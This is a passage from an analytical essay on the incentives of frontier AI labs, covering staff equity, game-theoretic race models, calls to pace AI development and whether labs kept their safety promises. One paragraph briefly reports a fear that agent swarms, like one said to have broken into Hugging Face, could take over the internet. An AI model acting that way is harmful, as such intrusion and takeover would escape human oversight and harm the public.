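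Until a lab goes public, employees can usually sell their shares only when the company arranges it. The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month* reported that in 2025 Anthropic offered to buy back up to a fifth of the shares of anyone who had worked there for two years, up to $2 million each. The sale it arranged in February 2026 required only one year, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic kicks off share sale for staffers of up to US$6 billion*. OpenAI held a $6.6 billion sale in 2025.

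Cameron reported in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (2026) that the options and other equity held by Anthropic's staff were worth nearly a quarter of a trillion dollars at the IPO price. Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, estimated that about 600 employees held more than $100 million each and that 5,100 of the 5,300 held more than $1 million. The research firm Sacra estimated that only about 2,800 people, including former staff, had $1 million in vested equity. Both relied on models because Anthropic does not publish individual holdings.

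### Meta's offers and who stayed

In the summer of 2025 Meta began recruiting for its new Superintelligence Labs, and Mark Zuckerberg often made the offers himself, OODA Loop reported. Sam Altman said on a podcast that Meta had offered OpenAI staff signing bonuses of $100 million. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, accused Altman of dishonesty and told employees that only a few people in senior roles could expect sums like that. The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher, turned down an offer of about $125 million over four years, then accepted when Meta roughly doubled it. That August OpenAI gave its research and engineering teams one-off bonuses, some worth several million dollars, according to Calcalist.

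Dario Amodei refused to match Meta's offers, saying it would be unfair to equally talented colleagues whom Meta had not approached. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports figures from the investment firm SignalFire on employees hired between 2021 and early 2023. Anthropic had kept the largest share after two years, at 80 per cent, against 78 per cent at DeepMind, 67 per cent at OpenAI and 64 per cent at Meta. But Fortune (2025) had published some of these figures by 3 June, before Meta made most of its offers, so they can't show that Anthropic's staff turned those offers down.

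A newer measure compares hires with departures among researchers and advanced engineers. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in 2025 Anthropic hired 22 for each one it lost, OpenAI 5.7 and Meta 3, while DeepMind's ratio had fallen to about 2 by the third quarter of 2026. The ratio reflects growth as much as loyalty. Two labs that each lose 100 researchers a year will have ratios of 2 and 20 if one hires 200 and the other hires 2,000.

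### What an employee gives up by leaving

Suppose a researcher joins a lab and receives 200,000 restricted stock units when its shares are worth $10, for a total of $2 million. The units vest evenly over four years, with none vesting in the first six months. By the time she thinks of leaving, the share price may still be $10 or have risen to $80.

| She leaves after | Forfeits at $10 a share | Forfeits at $80 a share | Keeps at $80 a share |
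|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months | $2 million | $16 million | nothing |
| 2 years | $1 million | $8 million | $8 million |
| 4 years | nothing | nothing | $16 million |

The higher share price means she gives up more by leaving, but it also makes leaving easier to afford. At $80, each further year of work brings her shares worth $4 million, instead of the $500,000 the company had planned. Such growth is plausible. Investors paid $5.61 for an Anthropic share in March 2025 and $58.90 in May 2026, according to Protos' *Anthropic was keeping its IPO share price secret*. A colleague who joins at $80 with the same $2 million grant gets only 25,000 shares, so the two could do the same job with stakes that differ by a factor of eight because of their start dates.

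An employee still has a financial interest in the lab after her equity vests. If she leaves with shares, she loses money when their value falls, and some exit agreements have put even vested equity at risk.

### Does the money change minds?

The best evidence that money can change beliefs comes from experiments that assign financial stakes at random. Before Israel's 2015 election, the economists Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen voters financial assets to trade. Those voters became more likely to vote for parties that favoured the peace process, and the effect persisted a year later. The stakes were tiny by AI standards. But the participants may have learned how much conflict harms the economy, in which case their stake informed them rather than biasing them.

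Shares also reward some risks that would be bad for everyone else, because their price can't fall below zero. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, points out that if AI kills everyone, the company's shares and bonds will be equally worthless. Suppose the researcher still holds all 200,000 shares at $80, and a rushed release would probably add $10 to the price but might cause a disaster that makes them worthless. If the chance of disaster is 1 per cent, her expected gain is 0.99 × $2 million minus 0.01 × $16 million, or $1.82 million. Even at 10 per cent, she would expect a small gain. The calculation leaves out the harm that a disaster would do to her and everyone else. Few researchers decide on releases, and probably fewer do this calculation, but equity gives them a financial reason to think the risk is small.

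### Or does the lab choose people who already agree?

Hiring can produce the same pattern without anyone changing their mind. Every candidate at Anthropic has a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock went to zero, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Another applicant wrote anonymously that they admitted they would be unhappy, and that the interviewer didn't seem to like the answer. Amodei has questioned whether newer employees are joining for the right reasons, a source told Axios.

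The question favours people who would accept the loss, but also people who can guess what the interviewer wants to hear. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. The question also can't bring in the people who most doubt the lab's strategy, because someone who thinks no careful person should build advanced AI is unlikely to apply.

Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that social status influences the choice even earlier. In Silicon Valley "doomer" has become an insult, and she thinks this discourages impressionable young people from careers in safety. Technical safety research seems less affected, partly because respected pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton have warned about AI's risks.

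Departures then make a lab more uniform. Suppose that 300 of a lab's 1,000 employees are seriously worried about its work, and that each year a fifth of them leave, compared with a tenth of the other employees. After three years, 154 worried employees and 510 others remain, so the worried share has fallen from 30 to 23 per cent. If the lab has also hired 2,000 people who stay, and one in ten of them is worried, the share is 13 per cent. With a smaller share of colleagues to back them up, the worried employees who remain may doubt their own judgement or stop raising objections.

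At a fast-growing lab, hiring probably affects what insiders believe more than departures do. Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 by September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. At least four in five of its employees at that point had therefore been there for less than two years.

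### How to tell the two effects apart

To tell whether money changes insiders' beliefs or selection determines which beliefs are common at a lab, a study would have to follow the same people over time. It could ask them anonymously how likely they think an AI catastrophe is before they join, every year while they stay, and after they leave. If money changes beliefs, individuals' estimates should fall as their financial stakes grow. If selection is the cause, individuals' estimates should stay fairly steady while the lab's average changes as people come and go. Interviews held only once, like those of Field and colleagues, can't distinguish between these explanations.

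Another test is to compare employees by start date. Anthropic's share price more than doubled between February and May 2026, so people who joined just before the rise have much larger stakes than people who joined just after, although both groups probably went through similar interviews. If the earlier group is clearly more confident a year later, money is the likelier cause, though their few extra months at the company might also have influenced them.

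The IPO will soon provide a third test. Staff could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell up to 35 per cent more after the company's annual results. If staff voice new doubts soon after selling, their shares probably affected what they believed, or at least what they were willing to say.

### Mission in place of money

Some people will accept lower pay for work they value. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the different job offers that each biologist in his study received. Employers that let their scientists publish research offered roughly a quarter less. Comparing different people hides this trade-off, because the best scientists tend to get both more freedom and more money.

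DeepMind may be seeing the reverse. In 2025 it tightened its publishing rules, with a six-month embargo on some papers. Nolan reports that the decline in its hiring ratio coincided with the change. A former engineer told her that people who joined before 2023 "thought they were joining an AI research lab" and then had to build products for Google. If they had accepted lower pay in exchange for scientific freedom, Stern's result suggests that they would now want higher pay or leave. But current and former staff also mentioned poor morale and the appeal of shares in labs that had not yet gone public.

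Timothy Besley and Maitreesh Ghatak model the general idea in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005). An employer offers a bonus if a project succeeds, and the worker chooses how hard to try. In a simple version, the best bonus for the employer is half the difference between what success is worth to the employer and what it is worth to the worker personally. If success is worth 100 to the employer and nothing to the worker, the bonus is 50. If success is worth 40 to the worker, the bonus falls to 30, but the worker's total reward rises from 50 to 70, and effort rises with it. Employers therefore gain by hiring people who believe in their mission, whether or not the employers are sincere about it.

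Besley and Ghatak also warned that workers who match an organisation's mission may resist changes to it. At an AI lab, this could help safety if staff who joined to make AI safe refused to follow a leader who stopped caring about safety, or harm it if staff who joined to build superintelligence fought a decision to stop.

Anthropic seems to fit the model. Axios reports that it does not negotiate over pay, yet 88 per cent of the people it offered technical jobs accepted, according to SignalFire's *What startups can learn from Anthropic's 80% talent retention rate* (2025). But at the IPO, its shares were worth six to fifteen times what investors had paid for them in 2025. Many who turned down more money from Meta probably ended up richer as a result. They couldn't have known that at the time, though many may have expected it.

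### Rich enough to leave

Someone with $100 million doesn't need a salary, but may stay at a lab because some of that wealth is still out of reach. Many Anthropic employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. For those who have already cashed out, status, colleagues and belief in the work better explain why they stay. Amodei told Fortune that at Anthropic "everyone has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason", and he speaks to the whole company about his vision every two weeks. An employee who resigns over safety loses that community and implies that their friends are doing something wrong.

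Some wealthy researchers leave their employers, but often to build AI elsewhere. David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on the game of Go, left after nearly 13 years to start a company now worth $5.1 billion. Money can let people leave an employer without making them less keen on the technology.

### Giving it away

Anthropic's seven founders have said they will give away 80 per cent of their shares, and the pledged shares were worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). People who wanted only to be as rich as possible would be unlikely to make such a promise. Amodei has written that the rich have an obligation to help with inequality, and that extreme concentration of wealth could "break society". Altman owned no OpenAI shares and earned $76,001 in 2024, according to Fore. He has pledged to give away at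 least half of his fortune, which comes from other investments.

The founders' pledges are not binding, however, according to Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told AsiaOne that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Even if the founders honour their pledges, they would keep about $4 billion each, roughly what Forbes thought each was worth in total in early 2026. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reported that they sold more than 23 million shares in the IPO, which comes to more than $270 million per founder. There is stronger evidence that Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, early investors in Anthropic, are indifferent to profit, because they have already moved their stake into a non-profit.

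The pledges are little evidence of whether insiders want control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters. Each can sell or give away 98 per cent of their other stock before losing a say in how that share votes. Employees who pledge shares also gain influence, thezvi found, because they get special shares, almost in proportion to what they pledge, that carry votes on certain limited matters.

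Anthropic donates up to three shares for each one that longer-serving staff give to charity. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* cites TechCrunch's estimate that employees had pledged about $23 billion and that the company might add $53 billion. Donors still have a reason to want the share price to rise, because a higher price means more money for their causes, and this motive is easier to be proud of than greed. TechCrunch expects much of the money to go to AI safety research. If it does, some of the organisations best placed to criticise Anthropic will also depend on its share price.

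## Why do people who fear the race keep racing?

Competition can make a lab hurry even if none of its leaders are greedy or vain. Leaders who expect their rivals to cut corners may conclude that holding back would only let someone more reckless win. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps show when that reasoning is sound.

### A game with two labs

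Suppose two labs are racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each chooses to be Careful or Fast without knowing the other's choice. Winning is worth 100 points. Labs going at the same speed each win half the time, and a Fast lab beats a Careful one 90 per cent of the time. The chance of disaster is 2 per cent if both are Careful, 15 per cent if only one is Fast and 20 per cent if both are Fast. A disaster cancels the prize and takes a further D points from each lab.

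A lab's average result is its chance of winning times the chance of no disaster times 100, minus the chance of disaster times D. If both labs are Careful and D is 100, each gets 0.5 × 0.98 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 47.

| This lab | Its rival | This lab gets, if D = 100 | This lab gets, if D = 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 47 | 41 |
| Fast | Careful | 61.5 | 16.5 |
| Careful | Fast | −6.5 | −51.5 |
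| Fast | Fast | 20 | −40 |

When D is 100, each lab does better by going Fast whatever the other does. Against a Careful rival it gets 61.5 instead of 47, and against a Fast one it gets 20 instead of −6.5. So both go Fast and get 20 each, though they would get 47 each if both were Careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. An agreement to be Careful would collapse, because each lab would gain by breaking it.

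Now suppose the leaders of both labs care more about the harm a disaster would do, so that D is 400. Both labs then do best when both are Careful, which brings each 41 points. Going Fast against a Careful rival brings only 16.5. But a lab that expects its rival to go Fast will still go Fast, because that brings −40, while being Careful brings −51.5. The labs can therefore keep racing even though both would prefer to be Careful together.

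The labs now need to trust each other, and how much depends on D. When D is 400, a lab should go Careful if it sees at least a 32 per cent chance that its rival will. When D is 250, the chance must be at least about 79 per cent. Promises alone don't create much trust, because each lab is better off with a Careful rival whatever it does itself. Even a lab that meant to go Fast would want its rival to believe it was going Careful.

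### Why an enormous danger may not slow a lab

Once D passes 630, Careful is the better choice even against a Fast rival. A well-meaning person should consider human extinction far more than six times as bad as winning is good, yet people who take the risk seriously go on building. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that he personally put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, Axios reported. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence.

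People who fear the race may keep racing because they don't think their own lab's speed adds to the danger. In the game, a second Fast lab raises the chance of disaster from 15 to 20 per cent. Suppose a lab believes the chance is 15 per cent either way, because its rival has already created the risk. Against that rival, it expects 42.5 − 0.15D from going Fast and 8.5 − 0.15D from going Careful. The disaster term is the same in both, so Fast is 34 points better however large D is.

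Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, built a full model on this cancellation. Two players decide when to deploy AGI. The loser gets almost nothing, and a catastrophe ruins both players no matter which one causes it. The size of the catastrophe therefore doesn't affect when they deploy, and they deploy even when they expect to be worse off on average. Tan predicts that smaller disasters won't slow them either, because the prize for coming first stays the same. The result assumes that the rival is already accelerating and won't stop, so it doesn't apply while the players can still hold back together.

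Tan proposes making developers liable for the harm they cause and sharing the prize. Sharing works well in the two-lab game. If the winner had to give the loser 40 of its 100 points, Careful would be the better choice against either kind of rival, even with D at 100. A lab that chose Careful over Fast would get 47 instead of 34.3 against a Careful rival, and 20.7 instead of 20 against a Fast one.

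Overconfidence pushes the other way. With D at 400, two Careful labs expect 41 points each. If one of them puts the chance of disaster from going Fast alone at 5 per cent, when the true figure is 15, it expects 65.5 points from going Fast. Any estimate below 10 per cent would make Fast look better than Careful. The other lab may be equally overconfident, in which case both go Fast and each lab's true expected score is −40. The "better us" argument depends on a lab's leaders believing that they are safer than their rivals, and that belief gives them an extra reason to speed up.

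### The race to the precipice

Real labs can cut safety a little at a time, and there are more than two of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016) allows for both in its model. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then picks a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. For example, a team with capability 1.4 and safety 0.9 scores 0.5 and loses to a team with capability 1.2 and safety 0.4, which scores 0.8. The winner then has a 60 per cent chance of causing a disaster.

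In the model, each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards rivals. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. OpenAI's founders were towards the upper end in 2017, when they feared that Demis Hassabis might become an AI dictator. A public-spirited lab that expects its rivals to misuse AI also has high enmity, and in the model it cuts safety just as a selfish lab would.

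When teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, a team that cuts safety slightly becomes more likely to win, but its win becomes more dangerous. The extra chance of winning matters more when enmity is high. The two effects balance when each team's safety equals μ divided by the product of enmity and the number of teams, capped at 1 (full safety). With μ at 2 and enmity at 1, two teams are completely safe, three run a 33 per cent risk of disaster, and five run a 60 per cent risk.

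The surprising result is that knowing more about capability makes a disaster likelier. For two teams with μ at 2, the formulas give these chances:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 33% | 19% |
| Everyone's | 42% | 23% |

When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows. If its lead is 0.3 and enmity is 1, it chooses a safety level of 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 instead, it chooses 0.6. The big AI labs are closer to this situation than to the others, because public benchmarks rank their models soon after release.

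The result concerns knowledge of capability, so it isn't an argument against letting outsiders inspect a lab's precautions. It also has exceptions. Teams are always safest when they don't know anyone's capability, including their own, but when μ and enmity are both low, teams that know everyone's capability can be safer than teams that know only their own.

### Labs ask for a way to slow down

In 2026 the labs began to describe their position in similar terms. On 4 June Anthropic became the first to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Six days later its CEO, Dario Amodei, wrote that governments should have the legal power to block dangerous AI, as reported in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

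"Pacing the Frontier", a statement that lab employees published on 28 July, says that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down unilaterally. It adds that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to set a pace for everyone (reproduced in Mowshowitz, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with support from a third party when the time came. Some signatories went further in their own comments. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "to survive, we must coordinate to slow down the race".

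In the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei asked for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. He also feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable swarm of agents like the one that broke into Hugging Face could take over the entire internet. He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were so weak that studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

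His plan has three steps:

1. Labs give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have.
2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Amodei stressed that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. That step addresses the weakness of promises in the two-lab game by letting someone outside the lab report whether the lab is being careful.

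This works only if the evaluators are independent, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that they will be. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that banks accept supervisors because the government requires it. He expects evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay to apply for jobs there. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, gets some of its funding from an organisation whose co-founder is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. METR says it takes no money from AI companies.

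### Who agreed, and who did not

Altman agreed with Amodei the same day and said OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Hassabis said the essay pointed "towards the right path forward", according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column by the policy professional Aditya Sinha, observes that none of the three men named a rate of progress, so they gave up nothing by agreeing.

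Jensen Huang of Nvidia took the opposite side at a San Francisco conference three days later. His advice was to "run as fast as you can", according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The week before, he had accused the labs of stressing security problems because they planned to sell security products. Nvidia sells chips to companies that are racing, so Huang has at least as much to lose from a slowdown as the labs have to gain from raising alarm. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, asked why the labs needed a government to stop them. If they feared superintelligence, he wrote, they could simply agree among themselves not to create it.

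Trump rejected a slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The White House later partly changed its position. Its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Amodei still asked for a law with five elements, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

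Competition law complicates Amodei's second step. Antitrust rules generally forbid competitors to agree to limit what they produce, and a joint limit on the pace of AI could look like such an agreement. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, warned that fear of legal action could deter labs from cooperating on safety, even if the fear was groundless. Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, reported that Amodei had asked for a waiver that would let labs discuss a joint limit. Soon afterwards, the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down was itself an illegal agreement.

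But antitrust law is a weaker excuse than it may seem, because it doesn't stop a lab from slowing down by itself or campaigning for a law that binds all of them. Altman said the labs could begin without an antitrust exemption. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse. In a statement on the New York State Assembly's website eight days before Amodei's essay, the sponsors of three state AI laws urged the labs to set up a mutually agreed pacing framework immediately.

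### The argument about China

Even if every American lab slowed down, countries would still face the same race. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that America couldn't pause because "the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead. Beijing was no keener on a pause. According to Alberto, the state-run Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and keep American dominance.

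Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, modelled two states that each choose to race or pause, assuming that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. If their leaders think a catastrophe would be a small loss compared with the prize, both states race. If they think it would be a very large loss, both pause out of self-interest. For losses in between, each state would pause if it trusted the other to do so, like the two labs when D is 400. When one state is well ahead, a fourth outcome is possible, in which that state pauses and the other races to catch up.

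In this model, leaders who believe the winner takes everything must fear catastrophe much more before they will pause. If other governments believe Bessent's statement, it therefore makes a pause less likely. Roussel and colleagues think fear of catastrophe is rising, citing expert statements and opinion polls. But they estimated the 15 per cent from surveys of researchers, who disagree widely. Two of the seven authors also work for the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence until it is safe.

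Sinha thinks that Amodei's plan assumes the fourth outcome. Under the plan, the United States would slow down and also widen its lead by restricting China's access to chips. In Sinha's reading of the model, the country behind stops when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, and chip controls do nothing to increase that fear. However, a wider lead would give the United States more room to be careful, as it does for the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

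It is unclear how much America could slow down now without losing its lead. Alberto thinks China is too far behind to overtake it during a slowdown. Sebastian Raschka, in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), estimated that in early December the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best public American one. American labs have stronger models that they haven't released, so the actual gap is probably larger.

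Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks which abilities the lead would be in, how long it would last, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination. If it wouldn't, the winner would gain less than Bessent supposes, and both countries would have more room to be careful.

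Checking compliance may be harder than agreeing on a limit. Sinha points out that the 1963 test ban covered nuclear explosions in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect. It left out underground explosions, which they couldn't. A data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. Amodei's plan for China therefore has four levels, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons up to a full pause. The US and Chinese governments have already taken a smaller step, a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

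### Lobbying as a test of sincerity

A lab's claim that it cannot stop alone may be true and still be convenient, because it lets the lab express alarm without giving anything up. The lab's lobbying is one way to test the claim. A lab that would slow down if its rivals had to should favour laws that bind them all. If it lobbies against such laws, competition can't be its only reason for hurrying. Supporting such a law is weaker evidence that the lab means what it says, since the law may also suit its business.

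OpenAI's lobbying fits poorly with its public support for AI regulation. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that the government should license powerful AI models. The next month, Time magazine published documents showing that the company had lobbied EU officials to soften the AI Act. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill on safety precautions and audits for the largest models, saying that such rules should come from the federal government. In September 2026, Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused it of trying to weaken or defeat proposals in several states to require outside audits.

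Bores is hardly neutral, because a political fund that Greg Brockman helped finance had campaigned against him. OpenAI told Axios that it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require, including a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents. Altman has said that OpenAI would welcome consistent federal requirements. Wanting one national law instead of fifty state laws is reasonable, but until Congress passes one, opposing state laws leaves the labs freer to race.

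Anthropic's record is more consistent. It asked for changes to SB 1047, then told California's governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. In 2025 it endorsed the state's later transparency law. Karpf believes that Amodei's concern is genuine, but says he has called only for regulation that gives Anthropic an advantage, such as requiring rivals to adopt tests that Anthropic already runs. The American Conservative adds that start-ups couldn't afford the rules as easily as Anthropic could. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei answered such charges in August by pointing to Anthropic's support for policies that slow frontier AI development. Sinha takes the charge seriously but sees evidence against it in the Pentagon's decision to blacklist Anthropic in March, since officials rarely punish a company that controls them.

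Musk's record is mixed. In 2024 he said that California should probably pass SB 1047, although the bill would have covered xAI. But Sinha reports that in August 2026 the heads of Meta, Nvidia and SpaceXAI called the president and killed a proposed self-regulator for the industry, arguing that it would entrench the three leading labs. Musk endorsed Amodei's essay a few weeks later. Sinha gives no source for the calls, and someone could oppose that body and still want a slowdown.

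Lobbying is better evidence about companies than about individuals. The researchers who signed "Pacing the Frontier" don't run their employers' lobbying, and some may not know much about it. But OpenAI's record suggests that the company would resist at least some of the rules that would let it slow down without falling behind competitors.

### What a single lab could do

The labs reply that if one of them holds back alone, less careful rivals may take the lead. A lab that stops altogether gives up its influence on the race, but it could slow down without stopping. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can use its lead to take more care over safety and still win, and Karpf observes that Anthropic is currently winning. He notes that Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public".

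Amodei doesn't claim that a lab can't show restraint on its own. In his November essay, he writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its lead for its mission. He considers a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but says that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't name a test result that would persuade him of this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

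Amodei also admits to a tension in Anthropic's strategy, because a leading lab can do more to pull others towards good practice but also accelerates the field. He says he asked recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them, and that those companies then nearly always took more interest in the practice. This is a plausible way for one lab to improve the others, but the only evidence for it is his own account.

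A lab that left the race would also reduce the number of competitors. In the model, with μ at 2, enmity at 1 and no team knowing any team's capability, going from three teams to two cuts the risk of disaster from 33 per cent to zero. But the model treats all teams as equally principled. If the lab that left was by far the most careful, its departure could increase the risk, so the case for staying depends on how accurately its leaders compare themselves with their rivals.

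In a clause Felstead quotes, OpenAI's charter promises that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. If every lab kept such a promise, they could all stop racing once a careful lab was clearly ahead. But OpenAI's leaders decide which rivals qualify, and people who founded or joined a lab because they distrusted the others will be slow to accept that any of them do.

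## Do safety promises hold when they become costly?

A safety promise is easy for a lab to keep until it conflicts with something else the lab wants. Outsiders can then compare what the lab said it would do with what it did, and ask whether its stated reason is the most likely explanation for its choice. OpenAI and Anthropic have each given up an important promise under this kind of pressure, but each has also held back when going ahead would probably have been more profitable.

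### OpenAI's promise to help a safer rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to help a careful rival that came close to AGI first. It said it feared a race late in AGI development "without time for adequate safety precautions". It left the details to case-by-case agreements, but gave "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

For years the promise required no sacrifice, because no such rival was ahead. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in 2023, still listed the promise among the ways the company had aligned its incentives with a good outcome. The list also included the cap on its shareholders' returns, which OpenAI abolished when it restructured in October 2025.

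By 2026, keeping its promise to step aside could have meant OpenAI giving up its business, since many people thought Anthropic was more careful and at least as far along. That April, Altman's *Our principles* (2026) set out a new statement of how the company would act, and Euronews (2026) reported that OpenAI no longer promised to step aside. Earlier that month, Altman had written on his blog that AGI has a "ring of power" that "makes people do crazy things", and that the only solution he saw was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. This view is much better for OpenAI's sales, and it also weakens the case for the old clause, which assumed that one project would reach AGI first and that the others should support it.

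OpenAI has not clearly broken the promise. The charter was still on its website in June 2026, and the company can always say that no rival is close enough to AGI, or careful enough, for the clause to apply. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, noted that OpenAI also deleted the word "safely" from its mission statement. That is weaker evidence, because the charter's summary of the mission never contained the word.

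### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

OpenAI made its next big promise in July 2023, when it set up the Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI much cleverer than themselves. It pledged the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years.

The pledge was smaller than it sounds, because it covered a fixed amount while OpenAI's total was growing fast. Sarah Friar, the company's finance chief, has put its capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 and about 1.9 gigawatts in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2 per cent of the 2025 total. (The true figure would be higher if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received.)

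Even so, Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team never got close to its 20 per cent. About half a dozen people familiar with the work told the magazine that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down requests for more chips. Leike resigned that month, just after Sutskever. He wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes struggled for computing power, and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its researchers into other groups. Altman agreed that the company had a lot more to do and said it was committed to doing it. Only OpenAI had the figures that could confirm or refute Fortune's report, and it did not release them in response.

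A chip shortage could explain what happened, since ChatGPT's customers and the next models needed the same hardware. But a lab that pledges a share of its computing power is promising how it will divide that power when it is scarce. Internal politics may also have mattered. Sutskever had voted to remove Altman in November 2023, and afterwards the team had a much weaker advocate at the top. Leike had joined Anthropic by the end of the month, which gave him a competitor's interest in the story. His complaint about computing power matches what Fortune's sources said, though some of them may have been his colleagues.

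OpenAI later closed two more teams. In October 2024 it disbanded AGI Readiness, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, as the team's leader, Miles Brundage, left. He said that neither OpenAI nor any other leading lab was ready. In February 2026 Platformer reported the end of Mission Alignment, about half a dozen people who explained the company's mission to staff and the public. Its head, Joshua Achiam, became chief futurist, and OpenAI described the change as routine reorganisation. OpenAI had never promised to keep either team. Safety staff who sit with product teams may catch more problems, but they also answer to managers who have products to ship. Three closures in 21 months suggest at least that OpenAI's leaders did not much value having separate teams for this work.

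### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its 2023 safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic defined levels of dangerous ability, matched each with safeguards, and committed to pause if it reached a level before the safeguards were ready (GovAI, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, under which the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

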